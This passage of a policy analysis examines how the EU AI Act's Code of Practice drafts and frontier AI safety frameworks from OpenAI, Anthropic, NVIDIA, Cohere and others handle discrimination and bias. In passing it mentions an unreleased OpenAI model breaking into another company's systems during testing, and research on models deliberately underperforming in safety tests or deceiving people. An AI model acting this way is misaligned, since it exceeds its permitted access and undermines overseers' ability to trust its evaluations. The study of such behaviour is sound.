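The Digital Services Act also can't fill the gap in the AI Act, because a company that sells its model to vendors of hiring software is not running a platform. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a developer that builds a model into its own very large platform is presumed to meet its AI Act obligations by following the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the company assesses the model and the platform together, because a recommendation system can show one biased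 output to millions of people.

### Discrimination in four versions of the Code

Article 3(65) is too general for developers to work out what to test, and the Code of Practice was supposed to add the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs to write the text, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

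| Version | Date | Risks that signatories had to assess | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
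| Final text | July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | An example to consider |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024) covered discrimination in a single line about large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, complained that the draft's list of risks neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" in favour of theoretical safety risks whose likelihood was unclear.

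The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* keeps "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that signatories commit to treating as systemic. Some accounts wrongly describe it as the version that made discrimination optional, perhaps because it also has a separate list of additional risks to consider, which includes privacy violations, surveillance, and harm caused by "model malfunction or bias".

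The second draft was also more precise about which discrimination counted as a systemic risk. Its examples were many organisations using models for high-stakes automated decisions, and a model passing illegal patterns on to many products. It excluded intentional misuse, so it would not have covered an employer who used a model to reject women on purpose. Companies would have had to define the level they considered unacceptable for every risk they identified, including discrimination.

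The chairs said they chose the risks on the compulsory list by considering, besides the conditions in Article 3(65), how fast the harm could occur, whether it could cascade, and whether anyone could reverse it. They also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk and whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it. In December 2024, then, the chairs apparently believed that a developer could assess a model for large-scale discrimination.

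Three months later, the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of optional risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote the optional list, which includes "risk to non-discrimination" alongside risks to privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. Companies no longer had to define levels of risk for anything on that list.

### The dispute over the third draft

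According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the chairs acknowledged that the optional risks, including discrimination, were serious. They justified the change by writing that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

CDT examined each of those laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, and a product built on a biased model may not be high-risk. If it is, its vendor must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, and redesigning a hiring tool may not remove a bias in the underlying model. Data protection law mainly concerns privacy. The Digital Services Act requires a developer to assess risks to fundamental rights only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. The Digital Markets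 Act, a competition law for the largest digital companies, requires no such assessment.

CDT also pointed out that the draft required developers to record how they looked for biases in their training data, but not to share this information with the companies that build products on their models. Those companies would therefore have had to find and correct biases without knowing what the developer had checked.

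Overlap with other laws is a poor reason for dropping discrimination in particular, because harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list even though the Digital Services Act also covers risks to elections and civic debate.

The chairs had a better argument in the text of Article 3(65). If only risks specific to advanced capabilities are systemic, and discrimination arises in models of every kind, then discrimination arguably does not belong on the list. The politicians who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the member states rejected this interpretation in a public letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen in March 2025. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that the negotiators argued that systemic risks can also result from the large-scale adoption of a model alone.

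The negotiators know what they meant to agree, but a court would give more weight to the words that Parliament and the Council adopted. Those words include "specific", but the Act also lets the Commission designate a model because of its impact, even if its capabilities are not among the most advanced. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that apparently fell below the computing threshold but that the AI Office could still have designated, partly because of how many people used it. If only risks from advanced capabilities counted, the developer of such a model would have duties under Article 55 but might have hardly any risks to assess. This is a good reason to think that a model's reach also matters to the definition.

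CDT argued that discrimination can meet the capability test anyway. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is evidence that one kind of bias can grow with capability, though other kinds have not followed this pattern.

The chairs' third reason was convenience. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the free-speech group Article 19, quotes the chairs' aim of making compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting an approach many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. A code that copies existing company practice will have the same gaps. But a voluntary code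 achieves little if developers refuse to sign it, and the letter's signatories suspected that the chairs were under great pressure to get as many companies as possible to join.

Like campaign groups, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, criticises the choice of compulsory risks in its response, *EU AI Act*. It notes that it had raised concerns about the first draft.

Defenders of the short list can also argue that a clean result on hiring bias before release could be falsely reassuring. Karvonen and Marks's tests with realistic prompts showed that a model's bias depends on how people use it, and a developer can't know every employer's settings or who will apply. And there is no agreement on how much disparity should stop a release.

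These difficulties are real, but they are reasons to test both the model and the finished product. If 20 vendors inherit a bias from a closed model, they can't edit the model's internals, so its developer may be the only company able to remove the bias at the source.

### What the final text requires

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) keeps the four compulsory risks but gives discrimination a somewhat firmer place than the third draft did. Discrimination appears in two parts of the final text.

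Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. It then gives examples, including non-discrimination, that signatories "will draw upon" when they list a model's possible systemic risks. Appendix 1.3.2 includes "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that could be a source of systemic risk. A developer could therefore treat discrimination as a risk in its own right and also consider bias as a possible cause of some other harm.

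Appendix 1.4 lists the four specified systemic risks. The entry on harmful manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as a campaign that targets one ethnic group with personalised propaganda. An ordinary biased hiring or lending model would not fall under that entry.

Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise and doubt that it will lead companies to assess discrimination in practice. Their doubt is reasonable, since a company has to do much more work if it decides that discrimination is a systemic risk.

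### The six contributing characteristics

A signatory decides whether a risk is systemic by comparing it with two sets of characteristics. The essential characteristics repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Appendix 1.2.2 adds six contributing characteristics, which inform the decision but do not determine it.

Discrimination most clearly depends on reach, because each additional employer or lender that uses a biased model exposes more people to it.

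It is much less certain whether large-scale discrimination depends on capability, because experiments on bias and capability have conflicting results. Capability may matter mainly because organisations hand over more decisions to more capable models.

A risk has high velocity if it can materialise rapidly and potentially outpace efforts to contain it. A faulty update could change decisions at thousands of companies overnight, but the gravest losses, such as ten years without work, build up slowly. Efforts to contain discrimination can be even slower, as the years of litigation over Workday's software suggest, but that hardly gives the risk high velocity.

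A compounding or cascading risk can trigger chain reactions or other systemic risks. Someone who can't find work may fall behind on debts and then have trouble renting a home, and developers may train the next model on the resulting records. Such a chain is plausible, but researchers have not measured how often a biased model starts one. It also spreads more slowly than a failure in a power grid or a bank.

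A harm can meet the fifth characteristic without being permanent, as long as putting it right takes extraordinary effort, resources or time. The Dutch benefits scandal would surely qualify, since the government was still compensating families in 2026, although harsh repayment rules caused most of the harm. A few months of extra interest would not qualify if the bank could refund it.

Asymmetric impact means that a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. The usual example is a small group of terrorists, but one developer's choice of training data could also affect millions of job applicants. The description fits hiring bias less well if every customer configures the model differently, so that the bias varies.

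Discrimination fairly clearly has one of the six characteristics and has two more in severe cases, but the other three are doubtful. Harmful manipulation is on the compulsory list, yet it might not do much better, because it can also build up slowly and be hard to trace to one model. Since the Code doesn't specify how many characteristics a risk needs, a developer that wants to leave discrimination out will probably argue that it fails the essential condition of being specific to advanced capabilities.

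### How discrimination could return to the list

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, drawing on the examples in Appendix 1.1. It then analyses their characteristics and sources and decides which are systemic. It must fully assess the four specified risks regardless of its own view of them.

If a company decided that discrimination was a systemic risk, it would have to describe scenarios in which the harm could occur, test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. Outside evaluators would normally have to test the model too. The company would also need criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, and could not release the model unless the risk met them.

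For example, a developer might decide that its model is acceptable only if realistic hiring tests show a gap between groups of less than one percentage point. The Code requires a safety margin, which the developer sets at 0.4 points. A measured gap of 0.7 points would then be too large, and the developer would have to reduce the bias or keep the model off the market.

The Code normally requires companies to define acceptable risk using measurable tiers of model capability. These tiers suit hacking better than bias, which is more a tendency than an ability. For risks other than the four it specifies, the Code lets a company use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The company chooses these criteria, so it could set a very lenient limit, but it would have to justify that limit to the AI Office.

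The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe, on a particular risk, as a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If nobody had looked closely at the old model's bias, a new model with the same bias might qualify for this exemption.

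Incident reports could also bring discrimination back into a company's risk assessment. Signatories must tell the AI Office within 15 days of learning that their model led, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if they never identified discrimination as a systemic risk. CDT had cited the same duty in the Act as a sign that legislators wanted the Code to cover risks to fundamental rights thoroughly. Under the final text, companies must consider information about serious incidents when they next list possible risks. A well-documented case of discrimination would therefore be hard to ignore, but the developer would first have to learn of it, probably from a vendor or employer reluctant to admit it.

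The AI Office could act sooner by stating in its own guidelines that large-scale discrimination can be a systemic risk. Companies would then find it much harder to dismiss the possibility. Signatories must consider relevant information that the AI Office publishes or sends to them, and they have agreed to read the Code in line with its guidance on the Act. In a note printed in the second draft of the Code, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for all developers, including those that don't sign, and that the list of risks might eventually belong in its guidelines.

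According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. Officials could use these powers to ask a developer how it had considered discrimination and why it had decided that the risk was not systemic.

Outsiders are much less able to find out what a signatory has decided. Each signatory must send the AI Office a full report on its model, including how it identified risks, but it has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A signatory that had ruled out discrimination could argue that the public did not need to know. A summary that doesn't mention discrimination could therefore come from a signatory that tested for it thoroughly or from one that barely considered it.

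## How frontier safety frameworks treat discrimination

Each company that signs the EU's Code of Practice decides for itself whether discrimination is a systemic risk. The companies' own safety frameworks suggest that most will decide it is not. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of 12 developers. Ten of the frameworks did not cover discrimination. The other two, from the chip maker NVIDIA and from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covered it but set no fixed level of bias that would stop a release.

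The omission also matters outside these companies. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

### From a named danger to a withheld model

A framework starts with a danger, such as an AI model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. The developer works out what abilities a model would need to create that danger and sets a threshold at that level. It then tests new models, usually before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and if those aren't good enough, it holds the model back.

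For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it can, for instance, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, required stronger safeguards.

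Companies can also loosen these commitments. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI explains. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

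Developers still hold models back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development.

### Why the largest developers leave bias out

Anthropic gives the clearest reason. It limits its policy to catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says these "are not the only risks we consider important", and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. One of the weapons thresholds sets the benchmark for catastrophe at an event at least as bad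 as COVID-19.

This is a division of labour and doesn't imply that Anthropic considers bias minor. But the policy requires Anthropic to publish reports on catastrophic risks and explain whether a model's benefits justify those risks, and it requires nothing similar for discrimination. Anthropic also aims to have outsiders review the reports.

OpenAI mentions bias only in passing, in a note explaining why it stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. The note lists "preventing bias in our products" among the subjects OpenAI would continue to study outside the framework. OpenAI did not explain why discrimination was never a tracked risk, but one reason may be its requirement that a tracked risk be "net new", meaning that nobody could have produced the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.

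Discrimination would have trouble meeting this criterion because pymetrics was already scoring applicants for many employers before 2021. Supporters of including discrimination would need evidence that employers and lenders use one general-purpose model widely enough to make its scale or cost new.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion also shows how much the law can affect which risks a company covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to comply with the Code of Practice. The Code lists manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks. If the Code's chairs had kept discrimination on that compulsory list, OpenAI would probably have had to include it too.

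A risk listed in a safety framework may still get little testing. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set no risk tiers for it, although it has set three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

The other three large developers' frameworks covered similar dangers in the versions METR compared in December 2025. Google DeepMind's covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Microsoft's covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

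All three companies defined their thresholds by what a model can do, which makes bias hard to include. Bias fits Meta's approach worst because Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. People can discriminate without AI, and a biased hiring model can do harm without anyone planning it.

### NVIDIA's fourth hazard

METR singles out NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks because they "emphasize domain-specific risks rather than focusing solely on catastrophic risk". NVIDIA's is the only one of the 12 that lists discrimination alongside weapons as a frontier danger. Its framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), names four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, and "at-scale discrimination", which it describes as "bias and unlawful discrimination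 enabled by AI systems". The four do not include loss of control, which is on the Code's compulsory list, although NVIDIA gives more autonomous systems a higher risk rating.

NVIDIA gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 using this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors can be 0.5, 1 or 2. Gradual harms get the lowest value for speed of onset, and hazards that are hard to find get a high value for detectability. The following table applies the formula to two invented hazards.

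| | Biased hiring model | Very unlikely sudden disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 (high probability) | 1 (very low probability) |
| Duration + speed of onset | 2 + 0.5 (permanent, gradual) | 2 + 2 (permanent, instantaneous) |
| Detectability + predictability | 1 + 1 (hard to detect, uniform) | 2 + 2 (latent, random) |
| Score | 20 | 16 |

The biased model gets the higher score, but this is weak evidence that it is more dangerous. The formula omits the number of victims and how badly each one suffers, so a disaster that killed a million people would score the same as one that killed ten. The scores also depend on judgement, since an assessor who called the bias "intermittent" instead of permanent would lower its score to 12. NVIDIA's template for disinformation shows a score of 49, which no combination of the listed values can produce.

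Simkin and colleagues name two public benchmarks for discrimination, BBQ and BOLD, and describe both as tests of biased language in open-ended writing. That description is right for BOLD, which has models continue passages about people from different groups, but BBQ consists of questions with fixed answers. Neither benchmark tests a decision about a job or a loan. Simkin and colleagues admit that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks, and suggest combining existing ones and having experts try to provoke biased or harmful outputs.

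NVIDIA gives frontier models the highest of its five risk ratings, so an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed assessment. But NVIDIA does not specify how much bias the committee should accept. When it published the framework, NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, which it defined as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, so putting discrimination on the list required little of the company at the time.

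The ratings for narrower products are less reassuring. NVIDIA gives financial services the second-lowest rating for intended use, below health care and transport. A specialised lending model could keep that low rating if it had no other risky features, and its engineers would only have to document their test results. The EU AI Act, by contrast, classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use.

### Cohere's high rating for biased résumé summaries

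Cohere describes how discrimination could happen in more detail than NVIDIA does. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) rates the likelihood and severity of example harms in the businesses that buy its models. The first example, rated high on both, is "outputs that result in a discriminatory outcome" when a human resources manager uses a model to summarise résumés. The harm to one person could be "the loss of an employment opportunity", and at scale it could become "societal harm for groups of individuals".

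The discrimination example is the only one of Cohere's four with a firm "high" for both likelihood and severity. Cohere rates malware as equally or more severe but unlikely, because businesses usually control how their staff use software. It also recognises that a safety measure can discriminate. If the measure makes a model refuse to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones, it harms the people who wrote the non-English ones.

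Cohere does not use thresholds for catastrophic risk, and unlike most developers it explains why. It argues that research on the likelihood of such risks is immature. Studies of biological weapons, for example, often measure whether a model provides information without covering the other steps an attacker would have to take or comparing the model with an internet search. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". A few months later, Cohere (2025) published a guide that based its whole account of AI safety on principles of algorithmic fairness.

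Cohere's argument for focusing on risks that can already be observed was stronger in February 2025 than it is now. Since then, one of OpenAI's unreleased models has broken into another company's systems during testing, so dangerous hacking by AI is also observable. The argument may still partly apply to biological weapons. But a company that waits until it can observe a risk will act too late if the first occurrence is a disaster. Waiting is less dangerous with discrimination, which harms people gradually and can be measured as it happens.

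Before releasing a model, Cohere requires it to show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions in tests of performance and safety. This gives the company a reason to fix a model that has become more biased. But the rule sets no limit on bias, so a new model that is as biased as the old one can pass. Small increases in bias could also add up. If each new version widened a gap between groups by 0.3 percentage points, and Cohere did not consider that significant, ten versions would widen it by three points.

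For many of its customers, Cohere also can't see how they use its models. In the résumé example, the data are in the customer's private cloud, which Cohere can't access. Cohere tells such customers that they are responsible for monitoring. So in this example, which Cohere rates high on both measures, only the employer could discover that the summaries were keeping some applicants from getting interviews.

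### Bias in system cards and usage policies

Developers that leave discrimination out of their frameworks still test for it and restrict some uses. They report the results in system cards or model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes results on the bias benchmark BBQ. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor, o3, on questions whose right answer is "unknown", and somewhat worse on questions that gave enough information to answer. OpenAI reported this alongside many other results and did not name a score that would have delayed the release.

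Some model cards contain only a warning about bias. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* advises developers to be especially alert to the historical biases that language models learn from their training data. Developers could do little with this warning unless they knew which groups and tasks were affected.

Developers have sometimes published much more useful research on discrimination outside their safety frameworks. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested Claude 2 on 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the age, race and gender of the person concerned. Without correction, Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disadvantage people over 60. Instructions in the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced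 the differences. In 2024, OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name. Where they did, the change reflected a harmful stereotype less than 1% of the time.

Both studies are a few model generations old, and neither company committed to repeating its study before every release. Outside researchers ran the hiring audits of 2026 models described earlier. A framework could make such tests routine, which would probably matter more than labeling discrimination "catastrophic".

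Usage policies set rules for customers. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has prohibited people from automating high-stakes decisions about employment, housing, credit and some other matters without human review. Anthropic also requires human oversight in several sensitive fields, including employment, but in 2025 it limited this requirement to consumer-facing uses. This limit seems to exclude a screening tool whose scores only recruiters see.

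Human review is a weak protection against gaps that show up only across many applicants. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022), a published internal rulebook, addresses these gaps more directly. It requires Microsoft's teams to minimise differences in outcomes between demographic groups in systems that affect access to things like jobs, housing and credit. The standard applies to what Microsoft builds, so it does not bind an employer that builds its own tool on a Microsoft model.

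### Two public bodies with narrower remits

Bengio and colleagues left bias out of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly to concentrate on the subjects with the greatest scientific uncertainty. Cohere did almost the opposite, concentrating on discrimination because a large body of research already documents it. Both choices are defensible, since a scientific survey is most useful on poorly understood subjects and a company can most easily act on risks that are already well understood.

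The UK institute's narrower remit has had a more practical effect, because the institute tests models itself. It had worked on bias before the government changed the institute's name and focus in 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2024 that the institute's early findings included biased outcomes, such as image generators producing mostly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person".

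Britain's AI Security Institute can examine some models before their public release, which few academic researchers can do. When it stopped working on bias, Britain lost one of the few independent checks that could have found a problem before release. A regulator can still investigate a biased product later, but by then employers may be using it. The government could restore this check by giving an equality regulator the same early access, without calling discrimination a catastrophic risk.

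### What a threshold for discrimination might look like

The table sets an invented framework entry for biased hiring beside OpenAI's entry for hacking.

| Step | Hacking (OpenAI's Critical level) | Biased hiring (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Attacks on military, industrial or other critical systems | A protected group loses job opportunities at many employers |
| Threshold | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Testers cannot rule out a gap between groups of more than one percentage point in interview rates |
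| Test | Hacking tasks, with the best available tools and settings | Matched applicants, with realistic employers' instructions |
| Safeguard | Stronger security and protection against misuse | Correct the model, and require employers to monitor selection rates |
| Holding back | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Do not license the model for screening applicants |

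The test would have to be large. Suppose the model gives two matched applicants different answers in 6% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in the audit by Gao and colleagues. With n pairs, the 95% margin of error on the gap is then about 1.96 × √(0.06/n). For 1,000 pairs, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so even a model with no measured gap would fail. For 10,000 pairs, it is about 0.5 points, and a model with a measured gap of 0.4 points would just pass.

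Even 10,000 pairs might not be enough if the developer makes many comparisons. If it compares ten pairs of groups under three sets of instructions, the model has 30 chances to fail. If the results were independent, an unbiased model would fail at least one comparison about two-thirds of the time. With 40,000 pairs for each comparison, these false alarms would almost disappear, but the developer would need 2.4 million replies. That is practical for a large company, though it is far more work than running BBQ.

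The threshold is harder to defend, because the harm also depends on how many applications the model assesses. The developer could add a second threshold for the expected number of lost interviews, but it would have to forecast how many employers will use the model and for what. The test would also miss disparate impact, as other tests with matched applicants do. To detect it, the developer would need pools of applicants whose work histories differ between groups as they do in real life, and some independent measure of who could do the job.

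### Three objections to the threshold

Frontier safety frameworks mostly deal with capabilities, whereas bias is a tendency, which is harder to rule out by testing. If a model can't plan a cyberattack even with the best tools and its refusals removed, an ordinary user is unlikely to get it to plan one. But a model that treats all applicants equally under 30 sets of instructions might discriminate under the 31st, and an employer can also tell it to reject women. A bias test can therefore cover only the ordinary uses that the developer thinks of.

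This makes discrimination harder to test for, but a framework can still cover it. OpenAI already studies the "ability and propensity" of models to deliberately underperform in safety tests, and Anthropic expects that developers will need evidence that their models have no propensity to deceive people. Uncertainty about untested conditions is a problem for capability tests as well as propensity tests. OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as a lower limit, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

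A second objection is that the harm depends on the employer. The same model could be harmless at a firm that uses it to draft job adverts and harmful at one that uses it to rank applicants. The invented framework entry therefore withholds a licence for one use rather than for the whole model. NVIDIA can similarly lower a model's risk rating by testing the model for a defined use and then technically restricting it to that use. Such restrictions work poorly for models that anyone can download and would be hard to enforce against a recruiter who pastes résumés into a general chatbot.

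The third objection is the strongest, because withholding a model could make discrimination worse. Suppose employers use an older model to assess five million applications a year from a minority, and its gap of 2 percentage points means that group gets 100,000 fewer interviews. A new model has a gap of 1.2 points, which would reduce the loss to 60,000. Because the new model fails the one-point test, the developer withholds it and the employers keep using the old one. The minority therefore loses 40,000 more interviews a year than it would have with the new model.

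When a developer withholds a model that can design weapons, its older models are usually less dangerous. Withholding the model still achieves little if a competitor releases an equally capable one, which is the reason Anthropic gives for no longer promising to act alone. With discrimination, the developer's own older products also contribute to the harm.

Cohere's rule would allow the new model to be released because it is less biased than the old one, which avoids the perverse result. A developer could combine the two approaches. It would release any model clearly fairer than the one it replaced, but would have to correct every model above the one-point limit by a fixed date, including those already on the market. The combined rule resembles Thomsen's standard, which compares a system with the available alternatives. It would still need a check on how widely employers use the new model.

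### Monitoring after release

These objections apply mainly to a single test before release. Supporters of inclusion can reply that a framework could rely on continuous monitoring, as OpenAI already accepts for harmful manipulation. OpenAI keeps manipulation on its list of risks while arguing that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand, because much of the danger lies in how people use a model. This argument applies at least as well to hiring bias.

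Companies are also willing to devote computing to monitoring when they consider a danger serious enough. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra at about 20%. Monitoring for discrimination would need much less computing, since it mostly involves comparing selection rates, but it would need information that developers don't have. A developer that processes a customer's requests might see the scores its model gives, but it usually won't know the applicants' ethnicity or whom the employer interviewed.

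Employers could provide that information if, as a condition of using the model for screening, they had to report how many people from each group applied and how many got interviews. One employer's figures would reveal little, because with 500 applicants from each of two groups, a gap of three percentage points in interview rates could easily be due to chance. If 500 such employers report to the same developer, the combined figures cover 250,000 applicants from each group, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

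The developer would then have evidence that no single vendor or employer could collect. It could also check whether many products built on one model all disadvantage the same group, a problem that the AI Act's high-risk rules miss. But it would have to examine different jobs separately, because the pymetrics study found that pooled results can hide bias in particular positions. It would also have to find out whether the model caused any gap between groups or whether the gap reflected differences in their applications.

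Employers would have reasons to resist. The reports could become evidence against them in court, many applicants decline to state their ethnicity, and a vendor could switch to a developer that asks for less. A developer acting alone would probably lose customers, so a rule for all developers would work better.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 precautions would work in four risk areas, one of which was discrimination and bias. Three precautions drew more than 60% agreement in every area: reporting incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The experts were not judging how grave each risk is, but their answers suggest that many of the measures in a safety framework could address discrimination as well as other risks.

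### How experts and the public rank the risk

In surveys, experts rank discrimination fairly high when asked about their concerns, but lower when asked about the worst outcomes. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and 5,400 other adults in the United States. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. The figures for inaccurate information were higher, at 70% of experts and 66% of the public. The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues did not rank discrimination among the five most severe risks.

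These results are compatible, because someone can be very concerned about a harm that is common and likely to continue while thinking that a less likely one would be worse. A framework for catastrophic risk is supposed to be about severity, so the study by Saeri and colleagues is more relevant to what belongs in one. The Pew figures are a better guide to whether people want companies to address bias.

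*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists structural discrimination among 13 categories of systemic risk, based on a review of 86 papers. This shows that researchers often describe discrimination as systemic, but the taxonomy does not rank the risks, and it can't show how many researchers would consider discrimination as serious as a biological weapon.

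Some critics of the frameworks worry more about talk of extinction distracting from present harm than about rankings. Hoes and Gilardi tested this complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks.

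The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every condition, they worried more about present harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that worrying about one makes people worry less about the other.

But the experiments tested the effect of reading a few headlines, not years of news coverage, and they measured opinions rather than money or staff. A person can worry about both kinds of risk more easily than a safety team can test for both on the same budget. When the British government narrowed its AI institute's focus to security, the institute stopped working on bias, although ministers also had political reasons for ending that work. To find out whether work on catastrophic risks crowds out work on discrimination inside AI companies, researchers would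 need to know how many people and how much computing each company devotes to each problem, and how those numbers have changed since it adopted its framework.
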